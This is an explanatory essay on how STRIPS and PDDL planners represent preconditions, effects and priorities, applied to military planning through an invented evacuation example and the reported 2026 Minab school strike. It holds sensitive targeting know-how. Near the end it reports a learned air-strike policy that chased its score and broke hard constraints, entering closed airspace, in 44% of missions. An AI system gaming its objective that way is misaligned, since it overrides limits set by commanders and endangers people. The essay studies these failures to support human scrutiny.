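# Explaining AI-generated military plans: preconditions, postconditions and priorities as a basis for ethical scrutiny

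## How planning software produces a military plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a desired one. Software that does this is called a planner. Researchers have built planners for robots, logistics and scheduling space telescopes, and armed forces have long been interested in using them to help the staffs who plan operations.

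A traditional planner works from a planning model, a written description of the relevant facts, the available actions, the goals and the costs. Because the description is explicit, a person can look up three things about any action in the finished plan. Its preconditions are the facts that had to hold before the action could happen. Its postconditions are the facts that the action makes true or false. Its priorities are the weights, costs or strict order that ranked it above another action. An operator (the person who uses the system and questions or approves its plan) can use all three when asking "why this action?" or "why not another?". The answers matter for ethics as well as efficiency, because a military plan affects people who are not part of its goal. People disagree about how much moral and legal judgement these answers can support.

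### States, actions and goals

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, for example that the robot is in room A and the door is open. An action is a permitted way of turning one state into another, and a goal is a condition that the last state must satisfy. A plan is a sequence of actions that begins in the present state and ends in one where the goal holds. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a study of how to simulate soldiers and their staffs, calls a plan "sufficing" if it merely reaches the goal and "optimizing" if it also does best on some measure of value.

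The standard way of writing actions down goes back to a robot. Around 1970 a team at the Stanford Research Institute was working on a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, nicknamed Shakey because its camera shook when it moved, which had to roll between rooms and push boxes around. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described the program that would plan its movements. They gave each action a name, preconditions and effects. Before the robot can push a box from one place to another, for instance, both the robot and the box must be at the first place. The effects come as two lists. An add list holds the facts that become true, and a delete list holds those that stop being true or that nobody can count on any longer. The two lists together are the action's postconditions, though the planning literature usually says "effects". (The same literature calls an action description an "operator",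 which has nothing to do with the person at the console.)

In symbols, an action $a$ is available in a state $s$ when all its preconditions are among the facts of $s$, that is, when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$. Carrying it out gives a new state:

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

To work out the state after an action, the planner takes the old facts, removes those the action deletes and adds those it makes true. Everything else carries over unchanged, which Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, call the "STRIPS assumption". An earlier system by their colleague Cordell Green needed explicit statements about what an action leaves unchanged, such as a rule that objects stay put while the robot moves. The assumption made such statements unnecessary, but it also means that the planner treats any consequence nobody has listed as one that does not happen.

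A planner can search forward or backward. Searching forward, it tries every action whose preconditions hold now, then every action available in each resulting state, and so on until it reaches the goal. Nilsson and Fikes thought this impractical on its own, since the tree of states becomes enormous when many actions are available. Searching backward, the planner starts from a goal condition that is not yet met, finds an action that would achieve it, and treats that action's unmet preconditions as new goals. STRIPS combined features of both.

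Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, gave researchers a common notation for planning models, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), published for a competition between planning programs. In a PDDL model, the domain describes what kinds of fact exist and what each action requires and changes, and the problem lists the initial facts and the goal. The committee wanted the notation to express only the "physics" of a domain, so they left out what they called advice, or hints about which action to use for which goal. An action without a stated precondition is always executable, so a rule such as "strike only authorised targets" constrains the planner only if somebody has written it into the model.

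The manual contains a military example. To represent a plan that evacuates friendly forces from an area and then shells it, the modeller makes it a condition of the shelling that no friendly unit is in the area. Ghallab and colleagues were illustrating syntax, not proposing doctrine, but a planner given only that condition could plan to shell an area full of civilians without violating anything in its model.

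Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged that the original framework assumed that only one action happens at a time, that actions take effectively no time, and that nothing changes except through the planned actions. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. The International Planning Competition's *PDDL2.1* added timed actions, which any model with a deadline needs in some form. However, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners handle only the STRIPS part of the language or a small extension of it. The assumption that only planned actions change anything fits war least well, because an opponent is also acting.

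### From mission to approval

Armies had planning procedures long before they had planning software. The Prussian army formalised tactical decision making in the early 1800s, partly to avoid depending on the occasional genius. The U.S. Army uses the military decision-making process, which *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) presents as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply doctrine and critical thinking to a problem. An older U.S. Army manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, sets out seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action (candidate ways of carrying out the mission), and the production of orders.

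The National Research Council described this process in terms a programmer would recognise. Staff officers begin with mission analysis, using a checklist in which enemy, terrain and troops describe the initial state, while mission and time belong to the goal. They then develop several courses of action, each a rough plan for getting from the initial state to the goal. They wargame each one against likely enemy moves, usually no deeper than action, reaction and counteraction, and score the results on criteria the commander has specified. The commander selects the highest-rated course of action, refines it and has the staff turn it into orders. In doctrine, wargaming accounts for the opponent's moves, which the classical planning problem leaves out.

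Real staffs depart considerably from this process. The Council relied on a 1993 review by the researcher Fallesen, which covered hundreds of studies and reports. When staffs produced three courses of action, people sometimes called them the best, the look-alike and the throw-away. Staffs often skipped the wargame or ran it superficially. They documented their assumptions poorly, kept no record of the alternatives they had considered, and often did not bring the finished plan back to the commander for a last review. In one study, however, early decisions led to better solutions, and commanders could spend the time they saved on refining the plan. These findings are more than thirty years old and concern human staffs, but they are a reasonable baseline for judging software, because the alternative to a machine's plan with its preconditions written down may be a human plan whose assumptions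 nobody recorded.

Software can enter at any of these stages, and the ambition is not new. The Council's 1998 survey already lists an Automated Mission Planner, intended for simulated company commanders, which would analyse terrain and then generate, simulate and select courses of action. A much more elaborate proposal comes from three South Korean researchers, two of them in the defence ministry and its research agency. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, go through the planning process stage by stage and assign a technology to each:

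- For mission analysis, a language model extracts the stated and implied tasks from the order that higher headquarters has issued. Other models combine maps, sensor reports and knowledge of enemy doctrine into an estimate of where the enemy is, including units that nobody has observed yet.
- For course-of-action development, the system generates candidates from data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces.
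- For analysis and selection, a simulated wargame plays each candidate against the most likely enemy course of action. The system then recommends one on criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability.

Park and colleagues think mission analysis demands the most precision of any stage, because an error there leads to flawed courses of action later. Their design includes hospitals and cultural sites as "civil considerations" in the terrain assessment, but the criteria they name for the final comparison do not include harm to civilians, unless "damage rates" is meant to cover it. They also assert that current AI, given adequate data, can generate all possible courses of action. They illustrate this with a battalion that has to secure a hill and a road, but offer no experiment to support it. They present the whole architecture as a proposal that still needs validation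 in simulation.

Their design also relies mostly on learned models and simulation, and is not built around a written list of actions and preconditions. A language model can also write an entire plan directly, without a planning model. A planner in the STRIPS tradition would fit most naturally into course-of-action development, when mission analysis has already supplied a start and a goal and the staff wants sequences of actions that connect them.

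### An evacuation by air or by road

In a small invented example, a force must move civilians from a town to a port within eight hours. An enemy radar makes the air route unusable, and the road is closed. At the start, the radar is on, its location is known, it is an authorised target, and a nearby clinic has power. The planning model contains four actions, each with a duration and a score for the risk to the crew.

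| Action | Hours | Crew risk | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike radar | 1 | 0 | target authorised, target located | radar off, clinic without power |
| Fly | 2 | 1 | radar off | civilians at the port |
| Clear road | 5 | 1 | none | road open |
| Drive | 2 | 1 | road open | civilians at the port |

In PDDL, leaving the duration and the risk aside, the first row would look roughly like this:

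```
(:action strike-radar
   :precondition (and (authorised radar) (located radar))
   :effect (and (off radar) (not (has-power clinic))))
```

The planner can work backward from the goal. Two actions, flying and driving, put the civilians at the port. Flying requires the radar to be off, which is false at the start, so "radar off" becomes a new goal. Striking the radar achieves it, and both preconditions of the strike already hold, so the first plan is to strike the radar and then fly. Driving requires the road to be open, but it is closed at the start. Clearing the road opens it and has no preconditions, so the second plan is to clear the road and then drive.

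The first plan takes three hours and the second seven, so both meet the eight-hour limit, which is a hard constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Some longer sequences also fit. Striking the radar, clearing the road and driving takes exactly eight hours, but the strike does not help the drive and would needlessly cut the clinic's power. Strike-and-fly and clear-and-drive are the only plans without a wasted step. Both are sufficing in the National Research Council's sense, and which is better depends on how the model ranks hours, crew risk and the clinic's electricity.

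A person can check all of this by hand because the model is tiny. It has six yes-or-no facts (target authorised, target located, radar off, clinic has power, road open, civilians at the port), which allow 64 combinations, and the four actions can lead to only seven of those from the starting state. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, and a brigade's operation would involve far more than six facts.

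When the Shakey team began carrying out plans, they found that the state after an action often differed from the state the planner had predicted. Most such differences are harmless, so Fikes and Nilsson had their system work out, for each point in the plan, which facts must hold for the remaining steps to succeed, and check only those. In the evacuation, the only such fact after the strike is that the radar is off. The system would not check whether the clinic has power, because neither the flight nor the goal depends on it.

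### Scrutiny

A commander reading the plan may still care about the clinic. Scrutinizing a plan means asking for the reasons behind it and being free to reject or change it based on the answers. The commander might ask why the plan includes a strike, what else happens when the radar shuts off, or why the civilians do not travel by road.

Staff procedure already includes points where a human can review the planning. In Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, for example, the commander approves or modifies the results of mission analysis before the planning team sends a warning order to subordinate units. Park and colleagues want the interface of an automated system to clearly justify each predicted outcome, show the phase in which an advantage or disadvantage arose, and identify what may need adjusting. They also insist that human commanders keep final authority.

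In the evacuation, an operator who learns about the clinic could rule out the strike and run the planner again. It would return the road plan, which takes four hours longer but is still within the time limit. If the limit were six hours, the planner would return no plan, and the operator would have to decide whether getting the civilians out justifies cutting off the clinic.

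## Preconditions and postconditions

In the evacuation example, an operator could object to the radar strike because somebody had listed the clinic's loss of power among its postconditions. What a reader can learn from a plan depends on what its authors wrote down and on whether the reader understands what kind of entry each item is. Readers may take "precondition" to mean "reason" and "postcondition" to mean "consequence", but the terms are not equivalent.

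### Preconditions

A precondition must hold in the planning model before an action can happen, but the planner need not choose the action when it holds. The radar strike has two preconditions: the target is authorised, and somebody has located it. Both hold from the beginning, and they still hold if the planner chooses the road and leaves the radar alone. Under a trigger, such as the rule "if an authorised radar is on, strike it", the same facts would set off an attack. Some extensions of PDDL include events that occur as soon as their conditions hold, but modellers use them for things the planner does not choose, such as a tank overflowing.

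A precondition does not explain why the planner picked an action. Suppose the operator asks "why strike the radar?" and the software answers "because the target was authorised and located". The answer is true, but it only shows that the strike was possible. The planner picked the strike because it turns the radar off, which the flight needs. Planning researchers call this relation between the two actions a causal link. People are probably most likely to mistake a precondition for a reason when it is a permission, since "it was an authorised target" sounds like a justification.

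An assumption is something people take to be true without the planner checking it. For the strike, the planner checks whether "target located" is among the current facts, but whoever entered that fact assumed the location was right. People also assume conditions that nobody entered in the model, such as the aircraft having fuel. When software reports that every precondition of an action holds, it has only compared the preconditions with the facts recorded in the model, without checking the radar itself.

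In the simplest models, a precondition has to hold only when the action begins. PDDL2.1, the version of PDDL with timed actions, lets the modeller require a condition at the start, at the end or throughout. If "no civilians near the radar" applies only at the start of the one-hour strike, the planner may schedule a civilian convoy to drive past ten minutes later. If the condition covers the whole hour, the planner has to keep the convoy away from the radar during the strike.

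PDDL treats all preconditions alike. For a person judging the plan, it helps to sort them by what would make them true:

| Kind | In the evacuation | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | radar off, road open | an action or some other event |
| Resource | aircraft fuelled, bulldozer available (both missing from the model) | enough supply, not yet used up |
| Permission | target authorised | a decision by someone with authority |
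| Informational | target located | somebody finding out |

A lack of fuel will stop a bulldozer from clearing a road regardless of how the model is written, but a lack of authorisation will not physically stop a missile from hitting a target. The precondition "target authorised" may also summarise an intelligence file, a lawyer's opinion and an officer's decision, all based on the information available on a particular date, yet the planner receives only a yes or no. An operator who asks why the strike is allowed can trace the answer only to that entry, unless the modeller also recorded who gave the authorisation, when, and on what grounds.

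Informational preconditions concern what the force knows, such as whether it has located the radar. Knowledge that something is absent is harder to represent. Planners in the STRIPS tradition treat any fact missing from the state as false (the closed-world assumption). The precondition "no civilians in the area" then holds whenever nobody has recorded any civilians, even if nobody has looked. Edwin Pednault's action description language (ADL), which he proposed in 1987 as an improvement on STRIPS, treats missing facts as unknown instead. The author of an ordinary PDDL model can get some of the same protection by requiring a positive fact, such as "area confirmed clear", that only a reconnaissance action can make true.

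### Postconditions

A postcondition records what an action changes in the model, while a goal is what somebody wants to be true at the end. "Civilians at the port" is both. "Radar off" is a postcondition that nobody set as a goal, and "clinic without power" is one that nobody wants. A consequence is what happens when the force carries out the action. The missile may miss, or the clinic may have a generator, but the postcondition in the model stays the same.

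A postcondition is intended if a later action or a goal in the plan depends on it, and a side effect otherwise. When the force strikes the radar and then flies, "radar off" is intended, because the flight needs it. In the wasteful eight-hour plan that strikes the radar, clears the road and drives, the same postcondition is a side effect. "Intended" here describes dependencies within the plan, and a commander's state of mind may differ.

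Some effects are conditional. The clinic might lose power only if its generator has no fuel. The fixed add and delete lists of a STRIPS action cannot express this directly. Pednault's ADL allowed effects with conditions attached, and PDDL has them too:

```
(when (not (fuelled generator)) (not (has-power clinic)))
```

Without conditional effects, the modeller has to split the strike into two actions, one for a fuelled generator and one for an empty one. With $n$ independent conditions there are $2^n$ versions, so ten conditions would require 1,024 versions of the same strike. A conditional effect also helps an operator find a remedy. In this case, the force could deliver fuel to the clinic before the strike.

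Delayed effects are easy to miss because they may occur after the plan ends. Suppose the clinic has batteries that last six hours. The strike takes the first hour and the plan to strike and fly ends at hour three, but the clinic doesn't lose power until hour seven. A check of the final state would show the civilians at the port and the clinic's lights still on. PDDL2.1 lets a timed action have effects when it starts and when it ends, so an effect six hours later needs a workaround, which the modeller may not think is worth the trouble.

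Finally, an effect may be probabilistic. Say the strike has an 80% chance of shutting off the radar and, independently, a 30% chance of cutting the clinic's power. The possible results are:

| | Clinic keeps power | Clinic loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Radar off | 56% | 24% |
| Radar still on | 14% | 6% |

There is a 6% chance that the patients lose power and the aircraft still cannot fly. STRIPS and ADL both require each action to have exactly one result in a given state, so neither can represent this table. One common shortcut is to plan with only the most likely result of each action. Here, that result is that the radar shuts down and the clinic keeps its power. The model would then omit the 30% risk to the patients, and so would every explanation based on it.

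### Why the lists are never complete

The evacuation model lists no preconditions for clearing the road, but the task needs a bulldozer, a driver, fuel, enough light to work by and a road without mines. A modeller could add all of these and still think of more. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper, he gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other, and further requirements can be added indefinitely. If people had to prove that every requirement was met, they could never conclude that a boat will get across.

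McCarthy's remedy was to make normality the default. In a later version of the idea, the rule about boats carries a general exception:

$$\mathrm{boat}(x) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{abnormal}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{canCross}(x)$$

McCarthy's technique of circumscription treats as few things as possible as abnormal, given the known facts. It concludes by default that a boat can cross, but that conclusion no longer follows if someone reports a leak and leaks count as abnormal. STRIPS is cruder because the planner in effect assumes that every unlisted qualification is met. If the person who wrote the preconditions did not think of leaks, there is no way to enter one.

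Some missing preconditions are easier to discover than others. If the modeller forgot that clearing a road requires a bulldozer, the road stays closed and the staff find out. But if the model doesn't require a check for civilians before a strike on a radar, the strike goes ahead, the radar shuts off and the aircraft flies as planned, even if civilians were standing next to the radar. Staff therefore tend to correct missing physical and resource preconditions through experience in the field, but they correct missing permissions and checks much less reliably, even though these matter more for ethical scrutiny.

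It is hard to list all of an action's postconditions because actions also have indirect effects. Jeffrey Finger named this the ramification problem in a 1987 doctoral thesis. The strike might damage a substation that also serves the clinic. The clinic would then lose refrigeration and its vaccines would spoil. If the same substation runs the town's water pumps, people would lose clean water too. An author who writes effects action by action has to repeat this chain for every action that could damage the substation.

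The alternative is to write general rules and let software work out the consequences. One rule might be that the clinic has power exactly when the substation works or the generator runs. This covers an air strike, a severed cable or a storm. But such a rule is ambiguous. If a strike disables the substation while the generator is off, the rule would be satisfied if the clinic lost power, but also if the generator started by itself, and each involves only one further change. Later researchers therefore gave such rules a causal direction, so that losing the substation can cut the clinic's power but cannot start the generator.

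Deriving effects saves writing and makes the author less likely to forget a consequence in one place that they remembered in another. But somebody still has to know that the radar and the clinic share a substation, or the effect can't be derived.

### Deleting the clinic's loss of power

A small edit to the evacuation model is enough to show what an omission does. Remove the last part of the strike's effects, so that the action turns off the radar and does nothing else:

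```
(:action strike-radar
   :precondition (and (authorised radar) (located radar))
   :effect (off radar))
```

The clinic has power at the start, so under the STRIPS assumption the edited model falsely implies that it still has power after the strike. An operator who asked would get a definite but wrong answer.

| Operator's question | Original model | Edited model | In the example's world |
|---|---|---|---|
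| Why strike the radar? | so that the aircraft can fly | so that the aircraft can fly | so that the aircraft can fly |
| What else does the strike change? | the clinic loses power | nothing | the clinic loses power |
| Does the clinic have power at the end? | no | yes | no |
| If the clinic must keep its power, may the force strike and fly? | no | yes | no |

Each answer from the edited model describes that model correctly. The planner's reasoning contains no mistakes, and a program that checked the plan step by step would pass it. The reason for the strike is the same in both versions, so an operator who asked only "why this action?" would notice no difference.

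The last row is the most troubling. Suppose the commander had set a hard constraint that the clinic must have power at the end. With the original model, the planner would have to reject the strike and send the civilians by road. With the edited model, it can return the strike because that model shows the constraint as satisfied. The patients would then lose electricity even though the commander set the right constraint and the planner applied it.

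A careful reviewer might still catch this omission. The fact "clinic has power" remains in the model, but no action can now change it, and software can list all such facts. Someone reading the list might wonder why nothing in a military operation could affect a clinic's electricity. This check works only if the model's author included the clinic in the first place.

### The school in Minab

The missing clinic is an error about an action's effects. A model can also be wrong about the situation before anyone acts, so that a precondition holds in the model but is false in the world. In a 2026 strike in Iran, a false military record had terrible results, though the software involved was of a different kind.

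On 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children, though other counts differ somewhat. The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the compound. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, according to The New York Times (2026), and satellite images showed public entrances, play areas painted on the asphalt and walls in blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016.

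The military's records were out of date. People familiar with the investigation's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had coded the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation which found that an analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a similar account from the Los Angeles Times and adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

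The role of AI is more contested. U.S. forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes as a data-fusion and decision-support program that helped officials identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. This is different from a planner in the STRIPS tradition, and none of these accounts describes such a planner helping to choose the school. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. The same officials said that some users relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is not clear why they expected this.

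A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), supports this position. The former officers and other insiders Albergotti interviewed blamed the people who compile target lists, and thought the compound had probably been on a list that the U.S. had built up over decades. These accounts disagree less than their headlines suggest, since in all of them the record was wrong before it reached Maven and the dispute is about whose job it was to notice.

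Much of this rests on anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). CNN reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) that, as of July, military leaders had not ordered the standard intelligence review that usually helps to establish what happened. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, or for the optional vetting step that checks the intelligence behind a target. Torpey reports that UN investigators have nevertheless concluded that the U.S. failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

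In planning terms, a precondition of the strike was that the building was a military objective. The record listed it as one, so a planner working from that record would have found the precondition met. If asked why the strike was allowed, it would have accurately reported the record's entry, even though the entry was false. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but an explanation that draws only on the planner's model cannot include either fact.

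Showing the age and origin of the entry might have helped more than the entry itself. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. The label "military facility, according to imagery from seven years ago" would give a reviewer more reason to ask whether the site was still military, but only if there was a reviewer. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the site before the missiles were launched. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that militaries rarely ask for software features that would prevent such harm.

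### Showing planners their assumptions

Software that puts assumptions in front of military planners is not new. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, by Russ and Valente, describes the Strategy Development Assistant, a tool they developed at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under a contract that apparently dates from 1997. Its users planned air campaigns by breaking broad objectives into narrower ones until each belonged to a specific aircraft flying one mission. They were wary of software that would generate the whole plan. They wanted to control each element and understand in detail the reasoning behind it.

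The tool therefore helped with one step at a time. A user picked an objective and asked for ways to break it down. The tool searched a library of templates, which drew on an expert's theory of air warfare, and offered those that fitted the situation. Once the user had chosen a template, the screen listed its possible sub-objectives, the tool's recommendation on each, and the assumptions behind that recommendation. In Russ and Valente's example, the tool recommends defending friendly sea lanes because the enemy can damage them. It does not recommend defending them against attack from the sea, because the enemy has no naval forces in range. The tool used military databases to determine whether each assumption was true.

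Most of these assumptions are not preconditions in the strict sense. A force could send ships to guard its sea lanes even if no enemy were in range, but it would have little reason to. The tool thus recorded the circumstances in which an objective is worth pursuing, which a STRIPS action leaves out.

Users could disagree with the tool in two ways. A planner who had heard that enemy ships were approaching could tick the objective that the tool had left out, or could correct the assumption about naval forces, and the tool would then revise every recommendation that depended on it. Russ and Valente thought that correcting the assumption made the tool more useful, because it left a record of why the user had departed from the advice. If later information contradicted the assumption, the tool could warn the user to review the decisions that rested on it.

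Much of the design work went into showing who had made each decision. The tool's recommendation appeared as a tick outside the box and the actual choice as a tick inside it, so a disagreement was visible at a glance. A menu beside them showed whether the choice was on "automatic" or "manual". The tool kept displaying its recommendation even if a user overrode it. An earlier version had shown the link between recommendation and choice as an open or closed drawbridge, which the designers liked but dropped as too obscure.

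The design would have prevented only some errors. The assumptions came from the templates, so nobody could correct on the screen an assumption that the expert had never thought of. Their values came from databases, so an assumption that was no longer true would still appear as true if the record was out of date. In a case like Minab, the screen would have displayed "military facility: true". The warning feature could have helped if the analyst's 2019 remarks had gone into a database connected to the tool, but they went into a separate system.

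Russ and Valente also report no trial with military planners, so it is unknown whether people under pressure would read the assumptions, let alone correct them. U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Even at five assumptions per target, reviewers would have had more than 5,000 to check.

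## Priorities among goals, rules and actions

Even when the evacuation model is complete and up to date, the planner may still find two plans that work and need a basis for choosing between them. People call that basis a priority, but in planning the word can mean a cost on an action, a weight on a goal, a place in a strict order, or urgency. If the software reports that crew safety "took priority" over the clinic, an operator needs to know which meaning applies, because some allow trade-offs and others do not.

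### Four meanings of "priority"

Costs are the simplest. Each action has a cost, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. For a plan $\pi$ made up of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$c(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a_i)$$

The planner can trade costs freely, so it will accept an expensive action that saves more elsewhere.

Weights apply to soft goals, which a plan may leave unmet. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, give each soft goal $p$ a value $u(p)$. The utility of a plan is the value of the soft goals it achieves, minus its cost:

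$$u(\pi) = \sum_{p \text{ achieved by } \pi} u(p) \;-\; c(\pi)$$

A planner that maximises utility will give up a goal worth 4 to save 5 in costs. Keyder and Geffner proved that the values of such soft goals, which a plan may leave unmet, can be converted into action costs. For each soft goal they add two artificial actions, one of which must be taken at the end of the plan. "Collect" has no cost but requires the goal to be true, while "forgo" requires the goal to be false and costs as much as the goal was worth. A planner that handles only costs then ranks plans in the same order as one that maximises utility. On 98 of 110 test problems, this method produced the best plan of any planner they compared. They wanted faster planning, but the method could also help an operator, because a sacrificed goal now appears in the plan as a step with a cost, such as "forgo clinic power: 4".

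A strict order, also called a lexicographic order, works like a dictionary. The planner compares plans on the most important objective and looks at the next one only if they tie. In the notation of *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025), where $J_1$ is the top objective and lower values are better, plan $\pi$ beats plan $\pi'$ when

$$J_k(\pi) < J_k(\pi') \quad \text{for the smallest } k \text{ such that } J_k(\pi) \neq J_k(\pi')$$

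No gain on a lower objective can make up for even the smallest loss on a higher one. If crew risk comes first and is measured to three decimal places, exact ties will be rare, so the clinic will rarely affect the planner's choice.

Modellers sometimes imitate a strict priority order with weights of very different sizes. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes the standard method, in which each objective's weight is some large number $B$ times the weight of the next. This works only if $B$ is large enough. For example, a weight of 1,000 on the clinic protects it only until the alternative's total penalty on the other objectives is 1,001 higher.

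A model can also leave some things unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed "rulebooks" for self-driving cars, which have to reconcile law, ethics and local driving culture. A rulebook orders rules by priority, but two rules may have no order between them. If nobody has ranked crew risk against the clinic's power, neither evacuation plan beats the other, and somebody has to choose. (Other researchers have written software that turns ethical principles into ranked rules, which a later section covers.)

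Urgency concerns what has to start first. One measure is slack, the time left over if work starts now:

$$\text{slack} = D - t - r$$

Here $D$ is the deadline, $t$ is the current time and $r$ is the time the work needs. Urgency is easy to confuse with importance. *How do we balance or choose between competing Principles?*, a discussion aid for UK defence teams that build AI, gives the example of a medic with two equally wounded patients, one of whom starts to deteriorate from an internal bleed. The medic operates on that patient first, although both patients' lives are worth the same.

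In the evacuation, the road plan needs seven of the eight hours, so it has one hour of slack. The strike and flight need three hours, so they have five. If the staff spend 90 minutes debating the clinic, they lose the road plan and only the strike remains, even though nobody decided that the clinic mattered less. A fixed deadline cannot be traded against anything. A modeller who wants a softer one can instead add a penalty for lateness, say 3 for every hour after $D$, and weigh it against the plan's other penalties.

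### Writing preferences in PDDL

Preference-based planning searches for the plan that best satisfies a set of preferences, which may not all be achievable together. The preferences are separate from the descriptions of the actions, so two commanders could use the same planning model with different preferences.

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added this to PDDL for the fifth International Planning Competition. The modeller labels a condition as a preference, gives it a name, and states in the "metric" what violating it costs. For the evacuation, with a price of 4 on the clinic's power, this would look roughly as follows:

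```
(:goal (and (at civilians port)
            (preference clinic-power (has-power clinic))))
(:metric minimize
   (+ (hours) (* 2 (crew-risk)) (* 4 (is-violated clinic-power))))
```

The planner must get the civilians to the port, but it may leave the clinic without power at a penalty of 4. To forbid that outcome, the modeller removes the `preference` label and leaves `(has-power clinic)` as an ordinary goal.

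Preferences can also apply to the whole course of a plan. `always` requires a condition to hold throughout, and `within` sets a deadline. Gerevini and Long suggest putting legal constraints and operating procedures into the domain description, so that every valid plan must satisfy them. They considered ranking preferences without numbers but chose weights as a simple first attempt. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, by Son and Pontelli, instead presents a language that lets users rank desires about a plan and combine the rankings.

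The wording of a preference can greatly change the penalty for violating it. Gerevini and Long use the example of tourists who should visit Paris. A single preference that all of them visit is violated once, however many miss out, whereas separate preferences for each tourist are violated once per absence. In a town with ten clinics and a weight of 4 on clinic power, the penalty for all ten losing power is 4 under the first wording and 40 under the second. An explanation that reported only the weight would be identical in both cases.

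PDDL3 also allows preferences inside an action's preconditions. If "area confirmed clear" is written as a preference, the planner may skip it and incur a penalty, although an operator reading the preconditions might assume it was compulsory. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which concerns updates to computer systems, is more cautious and makes only preferences that do not affect safety into soft constraints with a penalty.

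### The price of the clinic's electricity

Let the penalty for an evacuation plan be its duration in hours, plus twice its crew risk, plus $w$ if the clinic loses power. The strike plan takes three hours and has a crew risk of 1, while the road plan takes seven hours and has a crew risk of 2.

$$\text{strike and fly} = 3 + 2 \times 1 + w = 5 + w$$

$$\text{clear and drive} = 7 + 2 \times 2 = 11$$

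The planner chooses the strike when $w$ is below 6 and the road when $w$ is above 6. The plans tie at 6, so a weight of 6 makes the clinic's power worth six hours, or three points of crew risk.

This break-even point also depends on the other weights. If each point of crew risk adds $r$ to a plan's total instead of 2, the two totals are $3 + r + w$ and $7 + 2r$, which are equal when $w = 4 + r$. Suppose the staff have set $w$ at 8, which protects the clinic, and an officer then raises $r$ from 2 to 10 to better protect the crews. The break-even point rises to 14, and the planner goes back to striking the radar even though the clinic's weight is still 8.

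If the clinic's power becomes a hard constraint, the planner must reject the strike and take the road, whatever the other numbers are. It does so even with $r$ at 1,000, when the road plan costs 2,007 and the strike plan would have cost 1,003.

A hard constraint and first place in a strict order sound alike, and with eight hours available they give the same answer. They differ when the road plan no longer fits:

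| How the model treats the clinic's power | Eight-hour limit | Six-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Soft goal, $w = 4$ | strike and fly | strike and fly |
| Soft goal, $w = 8$ | clear and drive | strike and fly |
| First in a strict order | clear and drive | strike and fly |
| Hard constraint | clear and drive | no plan |

A commander who says that the clinic "comes first" might mean either of the last two rows, and the modeller should ask which.

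*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the score for a mission separate from its hard constraints. Several programs, which were learned policies rather than planners in the STRIPS tradition, were trained to plan air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator. The score gave 0.40 for destroying all the target value and 0.35 for bringing back all the crewed aircraft, with smaller terms for factors such as exposure to air defences and fuel. The three hard constraints were that at least 90% of the crewed aircraft had to survive, the survivors had to land with at least 15% of their fuel, and no aircraft could enter airspace closed by the rules of engagement, the orders stating when and how a force may use force.

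The program that optimized only the score scored highest, but it broke at least one limit in 44% of its test missions. The score did not account for closed airspace, so entering it carried no direct penalty. Bagci and colleagues' own method, which chose only among plans that passed a learned risk check, kept its estimated violation rate at or below 5% in every scenario.

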